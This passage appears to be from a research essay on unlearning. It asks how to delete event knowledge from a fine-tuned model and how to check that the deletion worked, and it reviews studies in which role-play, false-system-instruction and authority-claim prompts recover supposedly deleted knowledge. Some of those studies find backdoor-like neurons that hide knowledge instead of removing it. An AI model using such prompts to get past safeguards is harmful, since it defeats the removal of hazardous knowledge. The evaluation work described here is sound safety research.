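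Removing every text about wrongdoing from the distillation data would reduce this problem but create another. A student trained from scratch might then have no way to learn the behaviour, so its failure to report would not be evidence about the dam model. The experimenter could measure this loss by distilling an unaltered copy of the dam model. If that student also fails to report, distillation is responsible. Distillation is therefore one of the better ways to produce a model without the knowledge, but a poor way to find out why the original model behaved as it did. Lightly damaged copies might avoid the worst of both problems, but Lee and colleagues did not test them on a disposition.

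### How the accounts themselves affect deletion

How a model learned a fact affects how easily the model loses that fact. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, fine-tuned models on facts about invented people and varied only how the training text expressed them. One dataset had 862 facts about 100 people, and the other used the invented authors from TOFU.

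They tried two deletion methods. One was gradient ascent. The other, called a task vector, trains a copy of the model heavily on the forget set, then subtracts the change:

θ_deleted = θ − α × (θ_overtrained − θ)

Wu and colleagues recorded how much target knowledge and how much other knowledge remained as they made each deletion stronger. They summarised the trade-off in a score that is about 0.5 when both disappear at the same rate and higher when the target knowledge disappears faster.

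Wu and colleagues found that the target facts were harder to delete when only those facts appeared in three wordings than when every fact had one wording. Deletion was easier than with one wording each when only the other facts had three wordings, and also when all the facts did. They suggest that varied wording leads the model to store facts in a more organised way.

The dam model is in the bad position if its fine-tuning data include several hundred accounts of one event and no other material that is repeated in different wordings. The developer could improve this by adding many versions of other material, such as accounts of a dam's construction or a town's history. None of the added material should involve reporting wrongdoing, since that would be another source of the behaviour.

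Mixing facts in a passage made deletion much harder. Wu and colleagues trained models on paragraphs about a person, then tried to delete one or a few of each paragraph's facts from the models. In nearly all cases the score was close to 0.5, meaning that the deletion removed the target no faster than everything else. When each training text contained only one fact, the score was generally around 0.6 or above. Deleting every fact in a paragraph worked better than deleting some of them. Giving each fact its own sentence also helped, even within the same paragraph.

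So the developer should explain how water pressure weakens a dam in a different document from the one that describes what Calder found, or at least in a different sentence. The developer can't separate the event from the behaviour this way, because the model learned both from the same sentences. Wu and colleagues studied pairs of facts, not a fact and a disposition, but their result makes it more plausible that a deletion would remove the two together. A task vector made from the accounts would be especially risky, because training a copy of the model heavily on them would presumably strengthen its readiness to report, and the method subtracts whatever the copy has learned. If the developer rewrites the accounts to make deletion easier, they should check that the new versions still raise the reporting rate to 80%, since a list of separate facts about Calder may not change behaviour as a story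 does.

A theoretical result suggests that some of this knowledge will be easier to remove than the rest. In *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, Chang and Khanna (2026) study examples that each combine a signal common to all of them with random noise of their own. The ratio of signal to noise is

SNR = ‖μ‖ / (σ√d)

where μ is the signal, σ the size of the noise in each dimension, and d the number of dimensions. If the ratio is low, a network can fit its training examples only by memorising their noise. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another, so undoing one example hardly affects the rest. If the ratio is high, the examples all depend on the same signal. Raising the loss on the forget set then pushes the network in almost the opposite direction from lowering it on the retain set, and the network tends to stay where it is. Memorised detail should therefore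 be easier to forget than shared structure.

The proof covers only a two-layer network that sorts artificial data into two classes. "Forgetting" means that the network's parameters move away from the solution that training found, which is a looser requirement than losing particular knowledge while keeping the rest. Chang and Khanna also compare upper limits on how strongly the examples are aligned, not the alignment itself. The limit for a very high ratio is at most about twice the limit for a very low one.

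Chang and Khanna's experimental results are consistent with this. They added noise to the pictures used to train an image classifier, so that it had to memorise more, then tried to make it forget a tenth of the pictures. After 450 steps, the loss on that tenth had risen to 2.5 with the least noise, 2.9 with a medium amount and 5.6 with the most. The runs varied too much for the difference between 2.5 and 2.9 to mean much. They did not test language models.

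If the result did extend to the dam model, a memo number that appears in only one account would be among the first details the model forgot. It would remember for longer that an engineer reported her own firm, because every account repeats this. The readiness to report might last longer still if the model relies on it in many other contexts, and that would help the test. But the gist of the story alone could be enough to produce the behaviour, so an experimenter who stopped the deletion once the model had forgotten names and memo numbers would probably stop too early.

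### Leaving the parameters alone

Some methods only make a model behave as though it lacked the knowledge. They take little compute and can't damage the model's parameters, because they don't change them. This also means the model still contains everything it learned about Calder.

The simplest method is to tell a model to ignore everything after a certain date. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) reports tests of this instruction on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, with three kinds of question. On direct facts, such as who is president, the instruction changed the answer to the earlier one in about 82.5% of cases. On words that have acquired a new meaning, such as "TikTok", it moved the definition towards the old meaning in about 70.0% of cases. The third kind of question was about things that a later event had affected. For example, a model told that its knowledge ends in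 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because it should not know about the pandemic that delayed them. The instruction succeeded on only about 19.2% of these questions.

The clinic scenario is most like the third kind of question, because it doesn't ask about Calder but her story may affect the answer. Models that reason at length before answering did better on these questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in about 71% of cases and OpenAI's o3 in about 51%. But a model may get the Olympics question right by recalling the pandemic, noting that it came after 2018, and setting it aside, in which case it is still using the knowledge. If a dam model with this instruction stopped reporting the clinic, it might only be working out what someone who had never heard of Calder would do.

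Asking the model to play a person who lacks the knowledge has the same weakness. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, a preprint from the company Dalpha, prompted five models to play survey respondents who had never heard of a particular product, substance or organisation. Two of the models each answered 96 questions about whether they knew a real item and, as instructed, neither ever claimed to know one.

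Their ratings gave a different result. For each real item, the researchers invented a twin with a similar name, such as "Psyllyer humb" for psyllium husk, a fibre supplement. On a scale from 1 to 7, the respondents rated real items with a good reputation 0.32 points above their twins on average (95% interval 0.24 to 0.41). Real items with a bad reputation scored only 0.08 points above theirs, but this average combined a gap of −0.57 for household chemicals, where the survey asked about the hazard itself, with one of +0.63 for brands. The twins were not perfect matches, so some of the difference may come from how the names look.

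This is direct evidence that a model can deny knowing something that still seems to influence its judgements. It also shows how an average can hide that influence. Knowledge of Calder might make the dam model more likely to report a falsified record and less likely to report a bully, without changing the overall rate. The experimenter should compare the rates for each kind of scenario as well as the average.

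A third substitute changes the model's output probabilities. In *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, Merchant and Levy (2025) use two small models to correct a large one. One small model, p, trains on the material to forget, and the other, q, on material to keep. If P is the large model's probability for a token, the corrected probability is proportional to

P × (q / p)^α

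where α sets the strength of the correction. Tokens that p finds much more likely than q become less likely in the output. Merchant and Levy also tried a version that simply blocks the tokens on which the small models differ most. Both versions significantly reduced how often Gemma 3 27B named companies from takeovers it had memorised, with almost no loss on a general knowledge test. Running two models with 4 billion parameters alongside it adds about 30% to the computing for each token.

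The correction would directly interfere with the behaviour. Suppose the large model gives a probability of 0.8 to reporting the clinic to "the regulator" and 0.2 to reporting it to "the manager". A small model trained on the dam accounts gives these 0.9 and 0.1, and one trained on other text gives 0.5 each. With α = 1, the correction lowers the large model's probability of "the regulator" from 0.8 to 0.31. It only makes the model less likely to write a word that is common in the accounts, without changing its decision about the clinic or its knowledge of Calder.

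Merchant and Levy found that on a benchmark of news articles, even trigram models, which predict each token from the two before it, worked well as the small models. A trigram model can't represent what Calder did or why, so much of the effect may come from blocking particular wordings. The method is also sensitive to format. If the small models predict a bullet point where the large one writes a company's name, the correction can become noise. If reporting fell under this method, the experimenter could not tell whether the behaviour had depended on the event knowledge or only on the blocked words. If reporting continued, the large model could still be using everything it knows about the dam.

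## Checking the deletion by questioning the model

After the deletion, the experimenter questions the model about Ruth Calder to find out what it still knows. A deletion can stop the model from recalling a fact when asked one way but not when asked another, so the experimenter needs to ask several kinds of question about every fact on the deletion list. Three models should answer these questions: the dam model before the deletion, the dam model after it, and a never-exposed model. A question is useful only if the dam model answered it better before the deletion than the never-exposed model does.

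Each question belongs in a new session, because the wording of one can give away the answer to another. Feng, Xu and colleagues warn in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some tests introduce so much new information that they teach the model the material again.

### Direct questions and paraphrases

Direct questions, such as "Who received the true readings?", reveal when a deletion has plainly failed. But they resemble the questions used in the deletion training, so the model may have learned only to answer that form of question differently.

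Paraphrases are questions about the same fact in other words. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Without Remembering*, tested 13 deletion methods on two models with several kinds of altered question. For example, if a model should forget that Prince William is the son of Prince Charles, the altered questions reword the original, use Charles's full name, ask who William's father is, or ask for the birthday of Charles's son. The methods consistently generalised poorly to such questions. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) also tests whether part of a name, together with some context, is enough to make the model recall the forgotten person.

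The models in *Erasing Without Remembering* could also still recall paraphrased answers, so whoever scores the replies should judge their meaning. A program that searches the dam model's replies for "the regulator" would miss "the dam safety authority".

### Multiple choice and answer format

A model that can't produce an answer may still recognise it in a list, and multiple-choice questions can detect this. However, a low score may reflect trouble with the format rather than missing knowledge.

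Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, scored the same multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology in two ways. Output-based scoring takes the letter that the model writes. Probability-based scoring takes whichever of A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability, whatever it writes. Before deletion, the model was right 66.5% of the time. After deletion with either RMU or ELM (erasure of language memory), output-based scoring gave about 30%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

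The two methods reached that figure differently. With ELM, 90% of the answers were in the right format, and about 30% of those were correct. With RMU, only 40% were in the right format, but about 40% of those were correct. Jang and colleagues counted every other reply as a random guess, so RMU's overall score was roughly

0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 25% = 31%

The questions that the RMU model could still answer with a letter may be the ones that the deletion disturbed least, so they don't show that knowledge lay hidden behind its badly formatted replies. Jang and colleagues found that the two kinds of scoring agreed closely across the methods they tested, and concluded that the answer format was generally not masking knowledge that the models still had.

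A score at chance can also come from a damaged model. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) examined a model that had been trained with NPO to remove knowledge of hazardous biology and scored 26% on multiple-choice questions. When a fifth option was added for not knowing the answer, the model chose it more than 90% of the time. When the options were removed and the model had to write an answer, it produced gibberish. The paper also describes the opposite error, in which a model picks the wrong option but gives the correct information in its explanation. The experimenter should therefore ask the model for a written answer as well as a letter, and record how often each kind of reply is in a usable format.

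### Completion

The prompts so far are all questions, and a deletion trained on questions and answers may not affect how the model continues a text. The experimenter can therefore give the model the opening of a new report about the Vellan dam and let it write the rest.

Prompting the model with an opening that includes the first word of the answer is a more sensitive test. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that a model could give a low probability to the first token of a deleted answer but become highly confident about the rest once given that token. A deletion may therefore have made the answer harder to start without removing the rest of it. But the first word is also a hint, and anyone could guess how a sentence about an honest engineer and "the regul" continues, so the never-exposed model has to complete the same openings for comparison.

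### Questions that need two linked facts

A model that no longer states a fact may still use it to answer another question. For example, the experimenter can ask which city has the office of the organisation that received Calder's readings. To answer, the model needs to know that the regulator received them, but the question doesn't mention the regulator.

Most tests of this kind use chains, where one fact leads to the next. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, compared six ways of linking facts. They had GPT-4o write the questions without naming the linking fact, then applied six deletion methods to three models. Their score is

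1 − (accuracy after deletion / accuracy before deletion)

The table gives this loss of accuracy for three of the methods on Llama 3.1 8B.

| How the question links the facts | NPO | Task vector | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single fact, no link | 71.9% | 59.0% | 22.0% |
| Chain from one fact to the next | 60.6% | 63.5% | 33.0% |
| General rule applied to a case | 63.0% | 52.7% | 6.8% |
| Another name for the same thing | 59.9% | 39.8% | 81.6% |
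| Something that several facts share | 44.3% | 69.4% | 87.9% |
| Elimination of the alternatives | 31.4% | 34.9% | 81.3% |
| Reasoning back from a consequence that did not occur | 26.8% | 27.6% | 10.6% |

The task vector removed about 60% of the model's accuracy on single facts and chains but less than 30% on questions that require reasoning backwards, so testing only single facts and chains would overstate its effect. RMU did much better on elimination questions than on single facts, while NPO did much worse, so a battery with only one kind of linked question could make either method look better than it is.

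These scores include lucky guesses. A question that rules out all but one candidate also helps a model that never knew the answer, which may partly explain why the losses on elimination questions are small. Another method in the comparison left Llama more accurate than before on three of the six kinds of linked question. Removing knowledge can't raise accuracy, so the scores must also reflect noise or changes in how the model answers.

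For the dam battery, the experimenter should keep only the linked questions that the model could answer before the deletion. The models that Dai and colleagues studied usually failed to chain facts they demonstrably knew, so many of these questions would be useless even before the deletion.

### Other languages

Translating a question changes almost all of its words but still tests the same fact, so it can catch a deletion that depends on English phrasing. Surrounding text in another language may matter more than translating the question itself. Of the changes Jang and colleagues tried, including translation and rewriting the question as a poem, placing Hindi filler text before the question stood out. It raised accuracy after deletion with ELM from about 30% to 57.3%. None of the other seven deletion methods showed a comparable rise.

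In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft compared plain translation with prompts that put the model under pressure. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on TOFU's invented authors and applied six deletion methods. Four changed the model itself (NPO, its relatives SimNPO and AltPO, and RMU), and the other two only added material to the input.

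With a forget set of 40 questions about two authors, forget quality (the p-value from TOFU) was 0.765 for RMU and between 0.919 and 0.999 for the other three methods that changed the model. The input-based methods scored 0.27 and 0.41, and their scores fell close to zero when the forget set had 400 questions. Gupta and colleagues therefore ran the further tests only on the four methods that changed the model.

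Gupta and colleagues translated the 40 questions into seven languages. Only 33 of 1,116 answers (2.95%) overlapped with the correct answer by more than a fixed threshold. The rate was 10% in German, 5% in Spanish, and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. This pattern is suspicious because, if the reference answers stayed in English, a correct reply in Arabic would share hardly any words with them and would count as forgotten. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check the threshold against human judgement. For the dam model, someone who reads the language should score the replies, or the experimenter should translate them back before scoring.

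### Questions under pressure

A model can respond to ordinary questions in any language by refusing or changing the subject. Prompts that apply pressure are meant to overcome a learned refusal. Gupta and colleagues had a second model write such prompts and revise the ones that failed. A third model, the judge, scored from 0 to 1 how much of the correct answer each reply revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a recovery.

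Averaged over eight kinds of prompt, the recovery rate was 72.8% after NPO, 74.7% after SimNPO, 75.3% after AltPO and 84.3% after RMU, compared with 87.5% for the model with no unlearning. Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), which presented the study in November, describes this as a gap between appearing to forget information and resisting its recovery.

| Kind of prompt | Lowest and highest recovery rate among the four methods |
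|---|---|
| Playing a role | 75.0% to 87.5% |
| Claim of authority | 82.5% to 90.0% |
| False system instructions | 85.0% to 90.0% |
| Direct demand | 77.5% to 82.5% |
| Hypothetical framing | 77.5% to 85.0% |
| Multiple choice | 45.0% to 70.0% |
| Structured reasoning | 60.0% to 82.5% |
| Completion | 72.5% to 95.0% |

Much of the recovery was apparently simple, since directly demanding the answer worked about 80% of the time. Forget quality can still be high in such cases, because it is calculated from the probabilities of prepared answers, not from what the model writes. With 40 questions, the measure can also miss large differences.

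The recovery rates depend on the judge, which was not very reliable. One person checked ten replies, chosen to cover all the methods and kinds of prompt, and agreed with the judge on seven. Two of the disagreements were over wrong answers that the judge had counted as recoveries. In one of these, the correct answer was that the author's parents were a florist and a game developer. The model's answer was an architect and a journalist, which scored 0.739. The third disagreement was over a correct answer that scored 0.190, just below the threshold. Ten replies are far too few to estimate the judge's error rate, as Gupta and colleagues say.

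They also report that the judge's scores correlated strongly with word overlap (0.924 across 1,280 replies), but this is weak evidence that the judge is accurate. Reisizadeh and colleagues show that on TOFU, word overlap can give a high score to a wrong answer, because the correct answers are full sentences in which only a few words contain the information. The judge may also score such answers highly.

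A model can also give a correct answer by guessing. The study counts it as recovery when the model says that an author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, but a never-exposed model might well guess that from his name. After NPO, the model also reproduced, word for word, a long sentence about how another author's parents had influenced his writing, which no one could guess, so some knowledge clearly survived. How much is uncertain without comparing the recovery rates with those of a never-exposed model under the same attacks, with the same number of retries.

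The dam experimenter can't find the best prompts on a model treated with one deletion method and reuse them on a model treated with another. Gupta and colleagues compared leakage on matching prompts after different deletions and found correlations from −0.02 to 0.29, so a prompt that recovered a fact after one method was hardly more likely to recover it after another.

### Repeated sampling

A model may give the right answer only occasionally. Many tests use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, so it gives the same reply every time. In ordinary use, the software usually draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, so a reply that greedy decoding never produces can still appear. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a deletion that looked successful under greedy decoding, but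 for 38% of the questions the upper bound on the expected leakage was above 10%.

Suppose the deleted dam model gives the correct memo number in 1% of its replies. A single attempt misses it 99% of the time. If the attempts are independent, the probability that it appears at least once in 200 is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

If the deleted knowledge never appears in 200 attempts, its true rate of appearing could still be as high as about 1.5% (the 95% upper confidence limit).

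Reisizadeh and colleagues turned this into a measure called leak@k, the expected score of the most revealing of k replies:

leak@k = E[ max(S₁, …, Sₖ) ]

S is the score of a single reply, which can be 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They drew 200 replies per question. If c of n replies are correct, the estimated probability that a batch of k contains at least one correct reply is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

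where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k replies from n. With 2 correct replies out of 200, a batch of 100 contains at least one about 75% of the time. This estimate varies less than one from a single batch, because it uses all 200 replies.

The table shows their results on TOFU with a model of about 1 billion parameters. A separate language model judged whether each reply implied the correct answer.

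| Model | 1 reply | 16 replies | 128 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.886 |
| After NPO | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.745 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.622 |
| After RULE | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.041 |

The retrained model had no training data on these authors but still scored 0.622 with 128 replies. Given enough attempts, a model will guess many answers correctly, so one correct reply in 128 is not evidence that it still remembers the deleted knowledge.

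Reisizadeh and colleagues designed the deletion method RULE for this test. RULE repeatedly samples the model's replies, adds the revealing ones to the forget set and trains again. They count its near-zero leakage as a success, which is reasonable if the aim is to keep information private. In the dam test, a score that far below the retrained model's would suggest learned avoidance.

The sampling settings also affect the result. A setting called top-p restricts each draw to the most probable tokens, up to a chosen total probability. When Reisizadeh and colleagues set it to 0.2, leakage on TOFU hardly rose however many replies they drew, because improbable tokens were excluded. Another setting, temperature, controls how varied the draws are. The experimenter should set both to 1 so that the replies follow the model's own probabilities.

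### The probability of the correct answer

Sampling is a poor way to find very rare answers. A reply with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has only about a 2% chance of appearing in 200 attempts. An experimenter who has the model can calculate the probability directly by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each given the ones before it. If a six-digit memo number has a probability of 1 in 10,000 in the deleted model and 1 in a million in the never-exposed one, some trace of the number has probably survived.

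This calculation covers only the wordings the experimenter thinks of, whereas sampling can turn up a correct answer in unexpected words. It is best to use both, and to calculate the probability of several correct phrasings and several false ones, much as TOFU's truth ratio does.

The result also depends on which text the experimenter scores. Jang and colleagues compared the probabilities of the letters A to D and learned little more than they had from the written answers. Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) reports a study in Anthropic's fellows programme that compared the probabilities of the answers' full text. The 23 models had been through unlearning to remove knowledge about cyberattacks, and their multiple-choice accuracy had fallen towards chance. In 14 of them, the correct answer was still the most probable for most of the questions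 that the original model had answered correctly. Some of those questions may be easy to guess, so here too a comparison with a model never exposed to the knowledge would show how much of the ranking reflects retained knowledge.

### Knowledge that no question reaches

The deleted dam model could match the never-exposed model on the whole battery and still retain some of the knowledge, because no finite set of questions can cover every prompt that might bring it out. Gupta and colleagues list several approaches they did not try, including attacks spread over a long conversation and prompts optimised with the model's gradients. The battery also leaves out any fact missing from the experimenter's list.

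Asking more questions would reduce these gaps, but knowledge can also influence a decision without appearing in any answer, as it seems to have done in the survey experiment by Lee and colleagues at Dalpha. The dam model might likewise fail every question about Calder but be quicker to distrust two identical readings because of what it learned about the Vellan dam. Scenarios like the clinic's false bills are the most likely to reveal such an influence, but they can't test for event knowledge, because a model with a disposition and no memory of the dam would report the clinic too.

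## Checking the deletion inside the model and by retraining

To look for knowledge of the Vellan dam that questioning doesn't reveal, the experimenter can read the model's activations, copy parts of the earlier model back into it, or train it briefly and see which facts return. Each method can also introduce information the model lacked after the deletion, so the experimenter has to run all three on the never-exposed model too.

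### Reading the activations

Each layer of a language model turns every token of the input into a list of numbers, often several thousand, called activations. The simplest tool for reading them is a linear classifier, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. The experimenter could run the deleted model on true and false statements about the dam, record the activations at one layer, and train a classifier on most of the statements to tell true from false. If the classifier also sorts the remaining statements correctly, that layer may still contain knowledge of the event. But the true statements may just be more plausible, in which case the same method would also work on a never-exposed model.

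A classifier can only choose among answers that the experimenter supplies. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget? Hidden-State Leakage in Model Unlearning*, used decoders, which write out an answer. A model's final step is already a decoder that converts the last layer's activations into a score for every possible next token. The researchers copied this step for each layer and trained each copy to produce the deleted answers from that layer's activations, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. They trained on 80% of the forget set and tested on the other 20%.

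They tried this on the invented authors from TOFU, on a set of news articles, and on hazardous biology. After almost every deletion on TOFU, the decoders recovered more than the model's answers revealed. On the news articles, several deletions stopped the model from reproducing the text, but decoders at several layers could still reconstruct a good deal of it.

The results for RMU, the method that scrambles activations, depended heavily on the type of probe. Earlier work with linear classifiers had found little knowledge left after RMU. RMU also gave the lowest score on multiple-choice biology questions, 31.2% compared with 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO. Yet the decoders recovered substantially more after RMU than those scores would suggest. Reisizadeh and colleagues point out that a model can fail a multiple-choice question because the ranking of a few letters is disturbed. Such a disturbance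 doesn't prevent a decoder from reconstructing a longer answer.

### What the decoder adds

During its own training, a decoder can learn what answers in the forget set usually look like. The decoder for Llama 2 7B, the model used for the news articles, has about 131 million parameters (32,000 tokens times 4,096 activations), which gives it ample capacity to do this. TOFU asks 20 questions about each author, so a decoder that has trained on an author's birthplace and genre may guess the other answers about that author more easily.

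A decoder may also recover a fact that the model inferred rather than remembered. One published example asks in what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. After three different deletions, the model answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, but decoders at a late layer gave the correct year, 2005. Newspapers widely reported the couple's civil partnership in December 2005, so the model could have inferred the year from pretraining without remembering the article.

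The experimenter can measure such effects by training the same decoder on the never-exposed model. Suppose a decoder recovers 35% of the test facts from the deleted dam model. If the decoder trained on the never-exposed model recovers 8%, the deleted model still contains some knowledge of the event. If it recovers 33%, most of the 35% comes from guessing. The test facts should be arbitrary details, such as memo numbers, that can't be inferred from the facts used to train the decoder.

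Reisizadeh and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument that a model can hide knowledge completely. The decoder calculates

scores = W·R + b

where R is the last layer's activations, and W and b are fixed parameters. Suppose that moving R in some direction v raises every token's score by the same amount. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so the output stays the same. Let S be the meaning of the answer, Z the next token and C the preceding text. Their theorem states that

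I(S; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N/τ²)

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² × Var(μ)

Here, I is mutual information, or how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. μ is the average position along v for a given answer, and N measures how widely μ varies. τ² is the variance of the noise along v, and ε measures how much v affects the output. If ε is zero, the output contains no information about the answer, but the activations can still contain any amount.

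The comparison is limited because only the second line holds the preceding text fixed. In an ordinary model, that text completely determines the activations, so if we hold it fixed in both lines, the activations also carry no information about the answer. If we let it vary in the first line, activations that only identify the question count as carrying information about its answer, even in a model that never learned the answer. The theorem therefore describes how knowledge could be hidden, but it is not evidence that deletions hide it this way.

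Information in such a direction at the last layer also couldn't make the dam model report the clinic, because it wouldn't change the probability of any word. Information in earlier layers is more worrying, since later layers can still use it. The experimenter should therefore record which layers a decoder succeeds at, as well as how often it succeeds.

### Deleting against a decoder

The same study proposes a deletion method, PARS, that trains the model to defeat decoders. It subtracts β × L_decoder from the usual combined loss, where β is a weight and L_decoder is the average loss of the best decoders the researchers can train at a chosen set of layers. The total loss therefore falls as the decoders do worse. On TOFU, the share of answers that implied the correct one was 26.7% before deletion, between 15.6% and 22.4% after the other methods, and 13.0% after PARS. With 64 attempts per question,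 the score was 84.3% before deletion and 73.7% after PARS. These figures don't support the paper's claim of "perfect" forgetting on TOFU.

PARS also greatly lowered a score that researchers use to detect whether a text was in a model's training data. The score was −1.8 before deletion, between −3.1 and −6.3 after the other methods, and −104.6 after PARS. A model that had never read about these authors would have little reason to find the texts so improbable, so the score suggests that PARS taught the model to avoid them, although Reisizadeh and colleagues count lower scores as better.

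An experimenter who uses a decoder to guide the deletion of the dam event can't also use it to check whether the deletion worked. A new decoder with a different design, trained on different facts at other layers, would be a fairer test, though the deletion may have hidden the event from that decoder too without removing it.

### Copying activations back

Activation patching replaces some of a model's activations with those from another run or another model, to see which ones change the output. In each layer, an attention component brings in information from earlier tokens. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), which many researchers regard as the main store of facts, then calculates

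m = f(W_K·x)

output = m·W_V

where x is the incoming activations. The rows of W_V are fixed patterns called value vectors, and the coefficients m set how much of each pattern to add. A deletion could change the value vectors themselves, or only the coefficients that select them.

Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tried to find out which. They used gradient difference and DPO to delete ten well-known concepts from each of two models with 7 billion parameters. They then restored one component at a time from the original model, in five consecutive layers at once, and calculated

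recovery = 1 − (distance from the original after restoring / distance from the original before restoring)

The distance is the mean squared difference between the two models' next-token scores, over the first 30 tokens of their answers to ten questions per concept. A recovery of 1 means the restored model matches the original.

| What they restored | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Value vectors, in any layers | Below 0.001 |
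| Attention outputs, from the middle layers on | Above 0.3 |
| Attention outputs, in late layers | Above 0.4 |
| MLP coefficients, in the last two or three layers | 0.8 or more |
| MLP coefficients and attention outputs together | Above 0.9 at the peak |

They concluded that the deletions leave the stored knowledge largely in place and change how the model retrieves it. This was early evidence that a deletion can work mainly through the last layers. They also found that as a deletion changed the model's answers about the target concept, its answers to unrelated questions changed too. So if the dam deletion acts near the output, it could change the model's answer about the clinic without removing anything the model knows about Calder.

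But the restored coefficients came from a model that was about to give the correct answer, so they may have supplied the answer themselves. In the extreme case, copying all of the last layer's activations would make any model with the same decoder give the original model's answer, even if it had never learned the fact.

For the dam model, the experimenter can patch the same activations into the never-exposed model. This is practical because both models come from the same original and presumably differ only slightly. If recovery is 0.80 in the deleted model and 0.75 in the never-exposed one, the patch probably carries the knowledge. If the figures are 0.80 and 0.20, the deleted model must be contributing to the recovery. Copying activations between layers of the deleted model, as Dai and colleagues did to help models chain facts, avoids this problem because the patch adds nothing from outside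 that model.

### What happened in 23 unlearned models

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that 14 of 23 unlearned models still gave most of the correct answers the highest probability. They studied individual MLP neurons in publicly available models, comparing the models before and after deletions meant to remove hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Each neuron adds a fixed value vector to the layer's activations, multiplied by a coefficient for how strongly the neuron fires. Shone and Dunlap concluded that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

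Infobae describes two ways in which this happened. In the models that looked best on the standard test of 1,987 multiple-choice questions, certain neurons fired 20 to 100 times more strongly on text about cybersecurity but stayed weak on other text. This added noise that disrupted the calculation of the answer. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, a behaviour that only a particular kind of input triggers. After deletion with gradient ascent, NPO or two other methods, the model still seemed to calculate the answer in its middle layers and then suppress it near the output.

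凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, reports that returning a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their state before the deletion made some of the suppressed answers the most probable again in several of the models. With two deletion methods, the internal signals on cybersecurity questions had all shifted in a common direction. Removing that shift raised the share of questions on which the correct answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

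Restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect, according to Infobae, so the result depended on which neurons were restored. It is unlikely that a few dozen neurons contained all the recovered answers, because Shone and Dunlap found in the companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons. The restored neurons had more probably been blocking knowledge stored elsewhere.

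This is better evidence of suppression than the 2024 patching result, but the recovery worked in only 14 of the 23 models. In the other 9, the deletion may have removed the knowledge, or it may have damaged the model so much that no probability ranking could reveal it. The study also didn't test whether any of the models could help someone carry out an attack.

In the dam test, a backdoor-like deletion carries the same risk as RMU, because questions about Calder might trigger the noise when the clinic scenario does not. To check for this, the experimenter can find the neurons whose activity on dam questions changed most after the deletion, then measure their activity while the model reads about the clinic. If they are inactive, continued reporting is poor evidence of a disposition. If they fire strongly, a failure to report may only mean that the noise disrupted the model.

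The restoration test also needs to be adapted for knowledge that came from fine-tuning, because neurons taken from the dam model before the deletion might contain facts about Calder, and putting them back would restore those facts. The experimenter can choose the neurons using half of the deleted facts and test recovery on the other half, then put the same neurons into the never-exposed model. If that model also gains the facts in the second half, the neurons probably contain them.

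Shone and Dunlap suspect that a method that truly removed hazardous knowledge might do poorly on today's tests, because that knowledge may be connected to other subjects that the deletion is supposed to spare. They suggest training models from the start to keep such knowledge separate. This problem should be smaller for the invented dam, because little else the model knows depends on it.

### Training on some facts and testing others

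In a relearning test, the experimenter trains the model briefly after the deletion. If the knowledge is still in the model, the model should recover it faster or more fully than a model that never saw it could learn it. In the simplest version, the experimenter trains both models on the deleted facts and counts the steps each needs to reach, say, 80% accuracy. Lee and colleagues found a difference of this kind between two models whose outputs were almost identical.

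However, the model with the dam knowledge deleted might also relearn it quickly because it has already been trained on accounts of inspections, so the model fine-tuned on the invented bridge scandal is the better comparison.

The final score can be harder to interpret than the speed. Reisizadeh and colleagues trained unlearned models on a small part of the forget set and then measured the models' knowledge of that set. The table shows their results for the news articles, scored from 0 to 100 by overlap with the correct text or answer.

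| Method | Article text: after deletion | After relearning | Questions: after deletion | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 22.5 | 73.2 | 53.4 | 57.1 |
| SimNPO | 13.9 | 78.9 | 47.1 | 52.7 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 | 41.3 | 50.1 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 26.8 | 40.1 | 45.3 |

Before the deletion, the model scored 56.3 on article text and 63.7 on the questions. With gradient difference and SimNPO, it reproduced the articles better after relearning than before the deletion. At least some of that improvement must be new learning, because relearning can't recover more than the model originally had. Feng and colleagues' warning that a test can teach the model the material applies here.

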